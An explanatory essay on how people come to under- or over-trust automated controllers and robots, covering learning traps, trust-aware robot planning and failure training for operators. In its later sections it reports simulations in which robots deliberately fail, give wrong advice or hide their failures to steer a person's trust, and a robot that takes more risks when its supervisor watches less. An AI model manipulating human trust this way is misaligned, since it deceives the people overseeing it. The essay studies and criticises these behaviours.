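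This happens because later results dilute a good start more than a bad one. If a learner's first two payoffs average +1, ten more with a mean of 0 bring the expected average down to 1/6. If the first two average −1, one more brings it only to −2/3. Good and bad starts of the same size are equally common, so the overall expected average is below zero. Denrell proved that the same happens with any distribution of payoffs, as long as a better start always leads to a larger second sample. The bias shrinks as samples grow, and a learner who fixes the number of trials in advance avoids it.

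A learner who collects more evidence after a bad start has the opposite bias, so her average comes out too high. Muir and Moray found that people monitor automation more when they trust it less, so a sceptical operator who leaves the controller running but watches it closely could end up slightly too favourable to it. Early bad results can therefore make her opinion too low if she responds by using the robot less, or too high if she responds by watching it more.

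Taking a plain average ignores how small some of the samples are, so a Bayesian learner, who allows for sample size, might seem safe from the bias. Denrell found that she is safe only on average. The operator with four tasks shows why. Half the time the robot fails at once and her estimate stays at 1/3. One time in six it succeeds and then fails, which leaves her at 1/2. In the remaining third of cases it succeeds twice, and her final estimate averages 3/4. Her expected final estimate is

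(1/2 × 1/3) + (1/6 × 1/2) + (1/3 × 3/4) = 1/2,

exactly where she began. This has to be so, because a Bayesian who could predict which way the evidence would move her would already have moved. But she is more likely to finish below 1/2 than above it. Low estimates are common and moderate because they rest on little evidence, while high ones are rarer and more extreme.

Denrell simulated Bayesian learners under the same rule of two trials and then either ten more or one more. In these simulations, 53.4 per cent of learners ended with a belief below the true average of all the options they might have met, and the share rose to 57.7 per cent when the payoffs were noisier. A manager who surveyed the operators of many different robots could therefore find that average trust matched average performance, even though most operators rated their own robot as below average.

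### Learning traps without bad luck

In these examples chance misleads the operator, but people can form a lasting false belief even when results are perfectly consistent. In *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, Rich and Gureckis (2015) had 101 people play beekeepers who chose whether to collect honey from a series of hives. Each hive held one of 16 varieties of cartoon bee, which differed in legs, bodies, wings and antennae. Players earned 2 cents for harvesting from friendly bees and lost 10 cents for harvesting from dangerous ones. Bees with a particular combination of two features, such as two legs and a striped body, were always dangerous, and all others were friendly. Some players saw a hive's result only if they harvested from it, while others also saw what would have happened at the hives they avoided.

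In a later test without feedback, players who had always received feedback chose correctly 81.5 per cent of the time, compared with 71.5 per cent for those who had received it only after harvesting. The second group tended to rely on one feature, for example by avoiding every bee with two legs. Avoiding these bees kept players from being stung by them, but also from discovering that many were friendly. The two groups' scores still did not differ significantly, partly because a few players with full feedback harvested from nearly everything.

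The trap is hard to remove. In *The limits of learning*, Rich and Gureckis (2018) report that people still fell into it despite several changes that the researchers had predicted would help. FORRT's replication database lists a successful 2023 replication of their first experiment, with an effect of 0.46 standard deviations compared with the original 0.60.

A pump controller could produce the same trap. Suppose it fails only when the incoming milk is very cold and the vat is nearly full. An operator who notices only the cold milk will take over whenever the milk is cold, including the many times the controller would have managed. She could wrongly believe for years that the controller can't handle cold milk, while trusting it in general.

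### Where the bandit picture fails

The bandit model counts each of the robot's failures as one lost success, which is far too little if a failure can destroy equipment or injure someone. With 100 tasks left, even a trial that revealed the robot's exact success rate would gain the operator only about eight successes on average, and she expects a 50% chance that the trial will fail. She should therefore never try the robot under these conditions if a failure would do more than about 16 batches' worth of extra damage. An accident serious enough to close the plant would also eliminate the later tasks in which she could have used what she learned from the trial.

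The basic model also assumes that the robot's success rate never changes. If it can change, old failures gradually become less reliable evidence of how the robot performs now, and giving up for good is no longer reasonable. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance each week that an engineer replaces the controller with a new one that the operator knows nothing about, and she cannot tell when this has happened. Her estimate of the success rate, which was 1/3 after a failed trial, should then drift back towards 1/2, reaching about 0.44 after 10 weeks. This partly justifies the drift towards an initial opinion in Gao and Lee's model. It also means that she should try the controller again from time to time, if each version lasts long enough for her to use what she learns.

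People in a learning trap may not do this. Lee, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning traps lead to change blindness in dynamic environments*, repeated the bee task with 214 people and, after 64 trials, changed which bees were dangerous. Among those who received feedback only when they harvested, 21 were following a one-feature rule that made them avoid the bees affected by the change. None of the 21 noticed the change, and 19 kept using the rule to the end. In a second experiment, leading people to expect a change did not help. Telling the dairy operator that engineers sometimes improve the controller might therefore make no difference unless she also has a reason to run it.

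Finally, the model adds up successes and failures without regard to who experiences them. When a railway signaller tests an automatic route setter, passengers are delayed if it chooses badly. Jacko notes that the law requires clinical trial subjects to consent, but nobody asks passengers whether they will take part in a signaller's experiment. A signaller would test too much if they ignored passengers' delays, and too little if they took all the blame for a failed trial while later shifts got most of the benefit. A railway company has to answer for the delays and gains from better routing over many years, so it is better placed than a single signaller to decide how much testing is worthwhile.

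### Making trials cheap

If a trial is too risky, the operator can look for a safer way to get the same information. The least risky way is to run the robot silently, so that it records what it would have done while she stays in control. Harrison and colleagues describe a similar problem in pricing. When a seller has two rival theories of demand, there can be one price at which both predict the same sales, and a short-sighted seller who settles on that price stops learning. A seller whose policy avoids that price finds the right theory exponentially fast. Manual mode is like that price because its results are the same whether the robot is good or bad. Running the robot silently makes manual mode informative. Players in the bee experiment who learned about the hives they avoided had a similar advantage.

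The operator has to check both her own choices and the silent robot's against what later turned out to be the right setting. Suppose each batch has two possible settings, only one of which is right. She picks the right one on 60 batches in 100 and the robot on 90, and their errors are unrelated. They are both right on 54 batches and both wrong on 4, so they agree on 58. If she judges the robot by her own choices, it appears to be right on only 58 batches, and she sees no reason to use it.

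That is simple for a one-off decision, such as whether a page belongs in a given pile, but harder for continuous control. If the controller had been in charge and had pumped faster than she did, the milk would have reached the valve at a different temperature, and the controller's next decision would have been different too. The record shows how the controller responds to situations she creates, but not whether it would have run the plant without problems by itself.

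Simulation fills that gap because the robot's own actions determine what happens next, and a simulation can include dangerous conditions that nobody would create on purpose. But an inaccurate simulator provides weaker evidence. If a simulated trial gives the same result as a real one 80 per cent of the time, one simulated success raises the operator's estimate of the robot from 0.5 to 0.6, equal to her own rate, whereas a real success would raise it to 0.67. Two simulated successes raise it to 0.68, so she can make up for random inaccuracy by running more trials. More trials will not help if the simulator is always wrong in the same way, for example because it leaves out how slowly a worn valve closes.

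Another option is to try the real robot on tasks where a failure does little harm. The dairy operator could test the controller with the heater turned down. Most errors would then leave the milk too cool instead of burning it, and she would lose time but no milk. Low-stakes tasks are often easy too, though not always. Success at a lower temperature is weaker evidence of how the controller performs in normal running, and starting a robot on easy tasks raises the same problem.

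Scheduled trials use the real robot on ordinary tasks, at times fixed in advance. Each carries the same risk as any other real trial, but how much evidence the operator gets no longer depends on her current opinion of the robot. Suppose she commits to ten trials before judging it. If its true success rate is 0.9, her estimate will fall below 0.6 only if it fails at least four times, which has a probability of 1.3 per cent. The operator who discounts later successes by a tenth would have abandoned the same robot at least 10 per cent of the time. But as Denrell and March pointed out, any protection against the hot stove effect also keeps people with poor options for longer. With a robot that succeeds 30 per cent of the time, she would lose three successes over the ten trials, and without the schedule she would probably have dropped it sooner.

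Ten trials suffice here because she remembers the results. In the minimal model, where trust drifts back between trials, forced use has to exceed about 24 per cent of occasions. Choosing the times at random also prevents her from scheduling the robot only for conditions in which she already trusts it. In Rich and Gureckis's simulation of the bee task, one group of learners received as much feedback as the trapped learners, but on randomly chosen trials, and developed no lasting bias.

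A strike on the London Underground provides field evidence for forced trials. Larcom, Rauch and Willems found in *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation* that a significant fraction of commuters were not taking their best route. The strike forced many of them to try another, and some made lasting changes to their habits. The effect was stronger for commuters living where the Underground map is more distorted, which suggests that poor information had kept them on the wrong route. Commuting is unusually well suited to such experiments because a bad route wastes a few minutes and the traveller sees the result the same morning.

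A plant could combine these methods by running a new controller silently until it has ruled out dangerous errors, then scheduling the controller to run a few real batches. It could repeat both steps after each repair or software update. Under that schedule, the dairy operator would have run the controller the morning after the engineer's visit, whether or not she trusted it.

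## What can a robot do to test or rebuild trust?

A robot can often choose which task to attempt next and when to hand one over, without waiting for someone to schedule a trial. A choice made partly because of trust is a trust-probing action, and it can serve two purposes. Suppose the pump controller offers to run one small batch. The controller gets some evidence of how far the operator trusts it if she accepts, and she gets some evidence about the controller if the batch then comes out well. The same action can serve one purpose well and the other badly.

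### Planning around trust the robot cannot see

A robot plans ahead using a description of the current situation (the state), the actions it can take, how each action changes the state, and the reward for each result. If the robot can observe the whole state, the planning problem is called a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, so the robot can ignore earlier ones. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), part of the state is hidden from the robot.

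The robot cannot observe a person's trust directly, so it keeps a probability for each level of trust she might have and revises these probabilities whenever she intervenes or leaves it alone. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward. It needs a model of how trust changes after each result, and another of how likely people are to intervene at each level of trust.

Like the operator in the bandit model, the planner will give up some reward to gain information, but testing the person's trust can also change it, because the person watches the result.

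### Why a good test can be a poor demonstration

Suppose trust is either high or low, and the robot starts with even odds. It attempts a risky task that people leave alone 90 per cent of the time when their trust is high and 10 per cent of the time when it is low. If the operator leaves it alone, Bayes' rule gives the probability that her trust is high:

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

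Now suppose the task is so easy that people leave the robot alone 90 per cent of the time with high trust and 80 per cent with low trust. The same calculation gives

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.53.

The robot has learned almost nothing. If her trust stayed the same, she would have to leave the robot alone on 19 easy tasks in a row before the probability reached 0.9.

The easy task is a much better demonstration. An operator with low trust lets the robot finish the easy task eight times in ten and the risky task one time in ten, so she is eight times as likely to see the robot work. When she takes over the risky task, the robot can infer that her trust is probably low, but she learns nothing about the robot. She may learn little from an easy success, though, if she already expected it.

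### Clearing a table

In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) used a POMDP to plan the actions of a robot arm that clears a table with a person. The table holds three sealed plastic water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. The arm reaches for one object at a time, and the person either lets it continue or moves the object herself. The team scores 1 point for each bottle the arm clears, 2 for the can and 3 for the glass, but nothing for an object the person moves. If the arm drops an object, the team loses 4 points for the can, 9 for the glass and none for a bottle.

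To learn how people behave, Chen and colleagues recruited 231 people online and got usable data from 222. Participants watched videos of the arm and decided whether to step in for each object. In one round of data collection the arm always succeeded, and in another it usually failed. Participants rated their trust on a seven-point scale before the task and after every object. In the model fitted to these ratings, new trust is a linear function of old trust plus random variation, with a different line for each kind of result. Success raised trust and failure lowered it, and failure lowered it more when trust was high. In a small-scale example of the disuse trap, trust stayed about the same or fell slightly when people stepped in.

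The other half of the model turns trust into behaviour. Trust determines b, the person's estimate of the probability that the arm will succeed with a particular object. She leaves the arm alone with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−v)), where v = b × (reward for success) + (1 − b) × (reward for failure).

The table below applies this rule to two invented people. One thinks the arm has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding with each object, and the other thinks it has a 50 per cent chance. The last column shows the probability, starting from even odds, that the robot's partner is the more trusting person, given that she did not intervene.

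| Object | Left alone by the trusting person | Left alone by the doubtful person | Probability that she is the trusting one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 71% | 62% | 0.53 |
| Can | 80% | 27% | 0.75 |
| Glass | 86% | 5% | 0.95 |

The glass is an excellent test, but a doubtful person rarely lets the arm finish with it. The can is a compromise because it is still a fairly informative test and dropping it is less serious.

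The evidence that trust belongs in this rule is weak. Chen and colleagues compared the rule with a version in which b never changes, and including trust improved the log-likelihood, a measure of fit, only from −156.40 to −153.37. The version with trust also has at least three more adjustable parameters. The Akaike criterion, a common correction for extra parameters, deducts one unit for each, which would cancel essentially the whole gain.

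They then tested the plan on new participants, with an arm that always succeeded. For comparison, a "myopic" arm ignored trust and took the most valuable object first, starting with the glass, then the can, then the bottles. The trust-aware arm began with the bottles and left the glass until last. It had no access to participants' trust ratings, so it had to estimate their trust.

In the online experiment, with 201 people, participants stepped in 54 per cent less often on the can and 31 per cent less often on the glass when the arm was trust-aware. In the experiment with a real arm and 20 people, participants never stepped in on the can when the arm was trust-aware, and stepped in 71 per cent less often on the glass. Teams with the trust-aware arm scored significantly higher in both experiments.

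However, average trust did not differ significantly between the two arms. Trust rose with success in both groups, and Chen and colleagues suggest that people who let the myopic arm take the glass at the start were especially impressed. The trust-aware arm seems to have done better because it reached for the glass after trust had risen. A rule of leaving the riskiest object until last would produce the same order, but no group tested an arm that used this rule without estimating trust. The experiments therefore support starting with low-risk tasks, but they don't show that the arm benefited from estimating each person's trust.

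The participants could also block a single attempt but could not switch the arm off. An operator in the disuse trap has switched it off, so a controller designed to start with easy batches cannot run any batch without her permission.

### Failing on purpose

Gaining trust is the wrong aim if the robot is likely to fail. Chen and colleagues simulated this case with an arm that drops the glass 90 per cent of the time. If the person lets this arm move the glass, the team can expect 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8 points, so it is much better for her to step in. The planned order reversed, and the arm went for the glass first, when trust was lowest and she was most likely to stop it.

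Next, they let the arm fail on purpose and cut the reward for a bottle to 0.3. The arm now started with the can to test how much the person trusted it. If she intervened, it inferred that her trust was already low and went for the glass. If she didn't, it deliberately dropped the bottles to reduce her trust and reached for the glass last, when she was likely to intervene.

Dropping all three bottles gives up at most 0.9 points, so it is worthwhile if it makes her at least 12 percentage points more likely to rescue the glass. At the original reward of 1 point per bottle, it would have to make her 38 percentage points more likely to do so.

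Over 10,000 simulated runs, this plan scored an average of −1.36 points, compared with −1.65 for an arm that tried to maximise trust. The trust-maximising arm started with the glass, partly because the person would probably step in and so would not see the arm fail. A robot that pursues trust for its own sake can therefore learn to hide its incompetence, which is how high-trust lock-in starts.

Chen and colleagues never tested deliberate failure on participants, so nobody knows whether people would react as the model predicts. The simulated arm also didn't have the option of touching nothing, which would have been better for the team than either plan, since both scored below zero. Chen and colleagues point out that their arm could not speak, whereas a human teammate could give a warning. If the arm could have asked the person to move the glass, it would have had no reason to drop the bottles.

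### Asking for help

In *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024) gave a simulated robot the option of asking for help. The robot, which has wheels and an arm, collects objects from grocery shelves while a person supervises through cameras. For each object, the robot can try to collect it or ask the supervisor to do so by remote control. The supervisor can also interrupt an attempt. An object is hard to collect if something blocks the arm's direct path to it, and the robot succeeds with 97 per cent of easy objects and 75 per cent of hard ones. A success scores 3 points, a request for help 1, an interruption 0 and a failure −4.

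The researchers built their model of supervisors from 33 people's behaviour, after excluding six who were inattentive or could not follow the instructions. In the model, trust is a hidden state that is either high or low. When the robot attempted hard objects, people left it alone 94 per cent of the time if their trust was high and 43 per cent if it was low. They almost always left it alone on easy objects, so those attempts revealed very little about trust.

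| Event | Estimated effect on trust |
|---|---|
| Success with an easy object | Low trust stays low |
| Success with a hard object | Low trust becomes high 64% of the time |
| Failure with an easy object | High trust becomes low 71% of the time |
| Failure with a hard object | High trust becomes low 33% of the time |
| Request for help with a hard object | Low trust becomes high 13% of the time |

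The last estimate has a standard error of 17 percentage points, so the data are compatible with requests for help having no effect on low trust. Mangalindan and colleagues suggest that asking for help makes the robot seem careful. That is plausible, but a request would be evidence of the robot's judgement, not its skill, because the supervisor does the task herself.

The best plan under this model is never to ask about easy objects, and to ask about hard ones unless the probability of high trust is above about 0.73. A much simpler calculation gives the same figure. If the supervisor leaves the robot alone, an attempt at a hard object is worth 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points on average, while asking is worth 1. The attempt is therefore better only if she is at least 80 per cent likely to leave it alone, which requires a probability of high trust of

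(0.80 − 0.43) / (0.94 − 0.43) = 0.73.

A robot that planned only for the next object would use the same threshold as the full plan. The full plan could have given up points now to rebuild trust for later, but apparently that would have gained little.

Another 18 people worked with the robot under both this plan and one that ignored trust and never asked for help, in random order. The median score was 84 with the trust-aware plan and 69 with the other, a significant difference. Participants also rated the robot more trustworthy after the trust-aware plan (50.7 compared with 44.9).

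Some of the difference in scores probably came from something outside the model. Each participant faced 20 easy and 20 hard objects under each plan. If the robot's success rates were the same as before, then by the model's figures, never asking would average about 76 points and no plan would average more than about 81. But the medians differed by 15 points. Luck could explain part of that gap, and so could supervisors interrupting just when they saw that the robot was about to fail.

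A robot that asks for help whenever trust seems low also risks putting itself in the disuse trap. Suppose the robot is certain that trust is high and then fails with a hard object. Its estimate of the probability that trust is high drops to 0.67, so it starts asking for help. Each request closes 13 per cent of the remaining gap to 1, and after two requests the probability is 0.75 and the robot resumes its attempts. If Mangalindan and colleagues had estimated that requests have no effect, a robot with the same threshold would have kept asking for help with every hard object. It would have succeeded only with easy objects, which does not restore trust in this model, and the supervisor would never again have seen it collect a hard one. Whether the robot recovers therefore depends on the estimated effect of requests, which is the least certain estimate given the data.

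### Do easy successes rebuild trust?

These results conflict with the table-clearing experiments, where success with a bottle did raise trust. This may be partly because the experiments measured different things. A seven-point rating scale can show a small rise in trust, but the model has only two levels of trust and can't show a rise unless it changes how often people interrupt. There may also be a real difference between gaining a newcomer's trust and regaining the trust of someone who has seen the robot fail.

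A further study favours easy successes. In *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, Mangalindan and Srivastava (2024) repeated the shelf task while eleven participants also had to keep a cursor on a moving ball. After each object, the participants rated their trust on an 11-point scale. In the fitted model, new trust is 0.92 times old trust plus an amount that depends on what happened. This amount is practically the same for an easy success (0.76) as for a hard one (0.78). It is 0.52 when the robot asks for help with a hard object and −0.12 when the person interrupts.

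From a trust of 4, an easy success would therefore raise trust to 4.44, a request for help would raise it to 4.20, and an interruption would lower it to 3.56. The gain from asking for help is less than half the gain from an easy success. These estimates are rough because they come from 11 people.

People with a second task interrupted the robot 9.5 per cent of the time, compared with 17.3 per cent in the earlier study. They may have been paying less attention rather than trusting the robot more. Mangalindan and Srivastava allow for this by making the chance of an interruption depend on both trust and engagement in the second task.

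Their plan uses the distinction to decide when the robot should attempt a hard object. The more absorbed the person is in tracking the ball, the less trust the robot requires before it tries, because she is less likely to interrupt. This raises the expected score, but it is slightly worrying that the robot takes more risks when she is watching less. In a test with only five people, the plan had a median score of 65.75, compared with 57 for a robot that never asked for help. Interruptions fell from 23 to 16, and the researchers report no test of significance.

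### Robots that respond to lost trust

A robot can also change how it does the task. Xu (2016), in *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots*, developed robots for teams in which a human supervisor occasionally takes over. Software estimates the supervisor's trust from moment to moment, and the robot acts more conservatively when trust falls. Xu reports efficiency gains in controlled experiments and in field trials with drones, wheeled robots and autonomous cars. *Towards Efficient Collaborations with Trust-Seeking Adaptive Robots* describes the wider aim as reducing manual interventions while seeking greater trust.

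If the robot becomes more cautious instead of asking for help, the supervisor can keep watching it work. But she sees it at its most careful, which is weaker evidence of how it will perform at full speed. Another part of Xu's framework lets people without technical training teach the robot while they help it. A takeover can then make the robot better at the task and more deserving of trust the next time.

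### When the best plan is to mislead

A robot that can predict how its actions affect a person's trust can also manipulate that trust. This can happen even when the robot and the person share a goal, if misleading the person helps to reach it. The arm that dropped bottles, for example, chose its actions to maximize the team's score.

*Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) reports a more extreme case in simulation. A person and a robot search 15 sites for threats. The robot enters each site first and advises the person whether to wear heavy protective gear, which slows her down but protects her from threats. The robot is rewarded only for saving time and keeping her unharmed. The probability that she follows its advice equals her trust in it. The simulation uses two models of what she does when she doesn't follow the advice. In the disuse model,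 she ignores the robot and relies on her own, less accurate information. In the reverse psychology model, she does the opposite of what it advised.

Suppose her trust is 0.2 and the robot is sure there is a threat. Under the reverse psychology model, she has a 20 per cent chance of wearing the gear if the robot advises it and an 80 per cent chance if the robot advises against it, so the robot gives the wrong advice. She then finds the threat, trusts the robot even less, and becomes more likely to do the opposite next time. Very low trust is about as useful to this robot as very high trust, because both make her predictable. When trust was near the midpoint, the robot preferred to lose it, because a failure counted twice as much as a success and so moved her to a useful extreme faster.

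Under the disuse model, the robot gave honest advice because its information was better than hers and bad advice could only make her choices worse. Whether it manipulated her therefore depended on what it assumed about her. In one set of simulations, trust started at 0.33 and the robot was accurate. When it wrongly expected reverse psychology from a person who merely ignored it, it gave bad advice on purpose, which put it in the disuse trap. Her trust had fallen to 0.22 by the end, and the average loss in time and health was 809 points. With the correct assumption, trust rose to 0.48 and the loss was 711.

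Guo and colleagues corrected this by adding a bonus for gaining trust, which shrinks as the mission goes on:

bonus at site k = 80 / (1 + e^(0.5k)).

The bonus is worth about 30 points at the first site, 6 at the fifth and almost nothing at the last. By comparison, wrongly wearing or leaving off the gear loses between 44 and 49 points. With the bonus, the robot gave honest advice in most situations when several sites remained. At the last site, it still misled people who distrusted it, because there were no later sites where their trust would matter.

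Honesty added little to the average loss when trust started high, but it sometimes added more when trust started low. When the robot correctly expected people to do the opposite of what it advised, the bonus raised the average loss from 768 to 833. When the robot expected this but people just ignored its advice, the bonus cut the loss from 809 to 763. No real people took part. Guo and colleagues cite evidence that people use reverse psychology on one another, but it does not show how often people do the opposite of what a robot advises.

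The bonus works in this simulation because the robot can gain trust only by being right. The arm that maximised trust could protect that trust by keeping the person from seeing its failures, and a bonus for trust would encourage such an arm to do this. A safer reward would depend on how closely the person's trust matches the robot's real success rate. This is hard to arrange because the robot would need to know both figures, and it can only estimate the person's trust.

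In *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (2019), Losey and Sadigh had participants share a pendulum task with a robot that sometimes unbalanced the pendulum deliberately. Participants became more involved, as the researchers had predicted, and their responses suggested that the robot had misled them about its objective. But this strategy could do worse than simpler ones if people did not learn from the robot's actions in the way it assumed. When the robot is unsure how people learn, the researchers recommend a setting that makes it take fewer such actions.

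### Is deliberate failure deception?

Deceiving someone ordinarily means making them believe something false on purpose. By that definition, deliberately dropping three bottles is deception, even though it is meant to help. A person who sees the arm drop them will probably conclude that it is bad at picking up bottles, which is false. She may also conclude that it can't be trusted with the glass, which is true. The model has only one number for trust, so it records her trust as better matched to the arm's abilities, even though she based her conclusion about the glass on a false belief about the bottles. The plan depends on Chen and colleagues' assumption that people do not expect the robot to deceive them. Responsibility for the deception lies with whoever gave the arm the option.

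The false belief could also do lasting harm. Muir and Moray found that distrust of one function spread to other functions of the same component. That is why dropping bottles might protect the glass, but the person might also later refuse to let the arm handle anything. The simulation leaves out this harm because the table-clearing task ends after five objects.

Telling people about the plan would remove the deception but would largely defeat its purpose. Suppose a person thinks a robot is equally likely to be good, failing 10 per cent of the time, or poor, failing 50 per cent of the time. After one failure, the probability that it is poor rises to 0.83. If she knows that the robot also fails deliberately on 30 per cent of tasks, the same failure raises the probability only to 0.64. She discounts the genuine failures too, because she cannot tell them apart from the deliberate ones. Designers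 who plant failures to keep operators alert face the same problem. If the robot instead admits to each deliberate failure straight away, genuine failures remain as informative as before, but the deliberate ones give her no information about its ability.

Explaining the robot's reasons does much less harm to the other actions. The robot can say why it is asking for help, and a success with a bottle is still a success even if the person knows that the arm started with the bottle to win her trust. She may reasonably give that success less weight as evidence of how the arm will handle the glass, which would make her trust more accurate.

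Telling the operator that a particular batch is a test of her trust could still spoil the test, because she might let the controller run the batch out of politeness, or watch it more closely than usual. Telling her at the outset that the controller sometimes chooses batches partly to learn how far she trusts it, without saying which ones, would avoid most of this. The controller could also ask her directly. Her answer might not match what she would do with a full vat of milk, but asking takes almost no effort and works even when the pump is in manual mode.

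## How can an over-trusting operator be brought to notice failures?

An operator in high-trust lock-in already has the robot running, so another trial will not help unless she notices more of the robot's failures. A supervisor can give her the task back for a while, let her meet failures in training, or plant failures in her real work. A designer can change the display so that she looks in the right place.

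### Taking the task back for ten minutes

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, used a flight simulation like that of the 1993 complacency study. Over three 30-minute sessions, people monitored an automated engine-status task for failures while doing other work by hand. In the middle of the second session, everyone in one group did the engine task by hand for ten minutes, then returned it to automation. In another group, only people whose monitoring had not yet met a set standard did so. Comparison groups left the task automated throughout.

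All the groups detected few automation failures during their first 40 minutes with the automation. After the ten-minute period, both groups with a manual turn detected significantly more. The gain outlasted the manual work, but only about 40 minutes of the experiment remained, so it did not test whether the gain would last a working day.

Suppose the effect lasts 40 minutes and then disappears. The dairy operator would need ten minutes of manual work in every 50, or a fifth of her shift. If the controller gets 90 batches in 100 right and she gets 75 right manually, the plant would lose about three extra batches in every 100. Asking only poor monitors to take a turn would reduce that loss, and it worked in the experiment. But a supervisor would have to know who monitors poorly, and in most plants real failures are too rare to reveal this.

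Van Den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues (2025), in *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight*, found little evidence that people notice more when they have their hands on the controls. Twenty airline pilots flew a simulated twin-engine propeller plane and faced two slowly developing faults, each once while flying by hand and once on autopilot. They noticed a failing engine after about 21 seconds by hand and 20 on autopilot, and ice building up after about 70 seconds by hand and 78 on autopilot. The second difference fell just short of statistical significance.

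The pilots did get different evidence in the two modes. When flying by hand, 13 of the 20 first noticed the engine failure from the plane's movement. On autopilot, 13 first noticed it from a falling pressure reading, perhaps because they had more attention to spare for the instruments. Two pilots flying by hand noticed the ice only when the plane began to stall, apparently because they had been correcting for it without realising. Older experiments that Van Den Eijkel and colleagues review also conflict. People who controlled a simple tracking task noticed a change in how it responded sooner than people who watched, but in simulated large jets the watchers noticed sooner when the plane left its path.

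The 2025 experiment measured what pilots noticed during manual flight, not whether they monitored the autopilot better afterwards, so it doesn't contradict the 1996 result. But it makes one explanation of that result less likely, which is that manual control gives people a better view of faults in general. The manual turn may instead have interrupted a habit of not looking, or reminded people what a fault looks like.

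Manual turns also give operators practice, and noticing a failure is of limited use to an operator who can no longer take over competently. In their first experiment, Manzey and colleagues had people manage faults by hand before and after a period with an automated aid. People whose aid left some or all of the repair to them got better at stabilising the system by hand, but people whose aid did the whole repair did not improve in the same way.

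### Meeting failures in training

Telling people that a machine can fail seems to help much less than letting them see it fail. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested this with an earlier version of the life-support simulation, in which an aid raises an alarm when something breaks and offers a diagnosis. They warned all 24 engineering students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of them, the aid also gave no alarm or diagnosis for two of the ten faults in training. These students had to record every fault they found, and the experimenter told them after each 20-minute unit how well they had done.

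The students then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. It handled the first nine faults correctly and stayed silent at the tenth. Of those who had only received the warning, 80 per cent overlooked this fault until the system was in an extremely critical state, compared with 18.2 per cent of those who had met silent failures in training. The trained group had also looked at more readings while nothing seemed wrong, about 19 a minute compared with 14.

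These groups were small (18.2 per cent is two people out of 11), but chance does not easily explain such a large difference. The difference had disappeared by the aid's second silent failure, three faults later, which 18.2 per cent of the trained group and 22.2 per cent of the others missed. The untrained group had apparently learned from one failure during the work what the others had learned in training. Failure training may therefore help most with the first real failure, which is also the one that a trusting operator is most likely to miss.

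The training did not help participants catch wrong diagnoses. When the aid finally gave one, 74 per cent of participants followed it, with similar proportions in the two groups. In an earlier study by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, summarised by Bahner and colleagues, the aid instead gave wrong diagnoses during training. Participants then checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, but they were no more watchful while it was silent.

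So people learned to distrust only the function they had seen fail, not the whole aid. This differs from Muir and Moray's finding that distrust spread between functions of the same component. The result is reassuring about disuse, but it makes training harder to design, because operators would not be prepared for failures the trainer did not think of. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* had seen their GPS fail with an alarm, and a course built on that experience would not have prepared them for the silent failure that led to the ship's grounding.

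One failure early in real work can also make operators less likely to accept a wrong diagnosis later. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, gave an earlier account of the second experiment in Manzey and colleagues' 2012 paper. For half of the 88 students, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. All 88 then saw either five or 20 correct diagnoses before a final wrong one. Two of the 44 who had met the early failure accepted the final wrong diagnosis (4.5 per cent), compared with nine of the 44 who had not (20.4 per cent).

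Among the students who worked with the aid for two hours, those who had seen it fail at the start checked more throughout. They opened 97.4 per cent of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0 per cent for the rest. The early-failure group had no errors after five correct diagnoses and two after 20, which could mean that the protection was wearing off, but two errors are too few to tell. The group with no early failure had more errors after five correct diagnoses (six) than after 20 (three).

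*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. These experiments suggest that experiencing the right kind of failure can reduce it considerably. However, no participant worked with the aid for weeks, and a lesson that lasts two hours might not last through a month of faultless operation.

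### Planting failures in real work

If the lesson fades, a supervisor can repeat it on the job. The established example is threat image projection in airport baggage screening. Software adds a stored X-ray of a weapon or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who flags the bag learns at once that the threat was artificial, and one who misses the threat also finds out. Screeners therefore see threats far more often than they would in real bags alone, and supervisors get a running score for each screener.

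A screener's score on projected threats is hard to interpret. Real bombs in luggage are so rare that an airport's own records can hardly show whether screeners with good scores would catch one. Screeners may learn to recognise the stored pictures, or the flaws where the software has pasted them in, and the score covers only the kinds of threat in the library. Each projected threat also holds up the queue. Results from airports may not carry over to operators, because a screener searches the image herself, whereas an operator has to doubt a machine that seems to be doing the job well.

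For the dairy operator, a supervisor could feed a false reading to the display so that a good batch looks spoiled, and see whether she reports it. Suppose he plants ten such failures and sets the pass mark at eight. If she notices each one independently with probability d, she passes with probability

45d⁸(1 − d)² + 10d⁹(1 − d) + d¹⁰.

An operator who notices 90 per cent of failures passes the test with probability 0.93, and one who notices 50 per cent passes with probability 0.05. The test separates these two well but is much worse at separating operators nearer the pass mark.

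| Share of failures noticed | Chance of passing with 8 of 10 | Chance of passing with 32 of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 80% | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| 70% | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.05 | Below 0.001 |

If a robot succeeds half the time and a person succeeds 60 per cent of the time, the break-even detection rate is 80 per cent. An operator who notices 70 per cent of the robot's failures would wrongly keep it running, but she would still pass the shorter test more than a third of the time.

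A test with 40 planted failures is better than one with ten, but it takes four times as long. If each planted failure takes two minutes to deal with, ten take 20 minutes and 40 take 80. Planted failures also have to be rare. If the controller really spoils two batches in every 100 and the supervisor plants one more, ten planted failures take 1,000 batches and 40 take 4,000. He could plant them more often, but the machine would then seem to fail much more than it does, and the operator would probably watch it more closely than usual, making her score too high.

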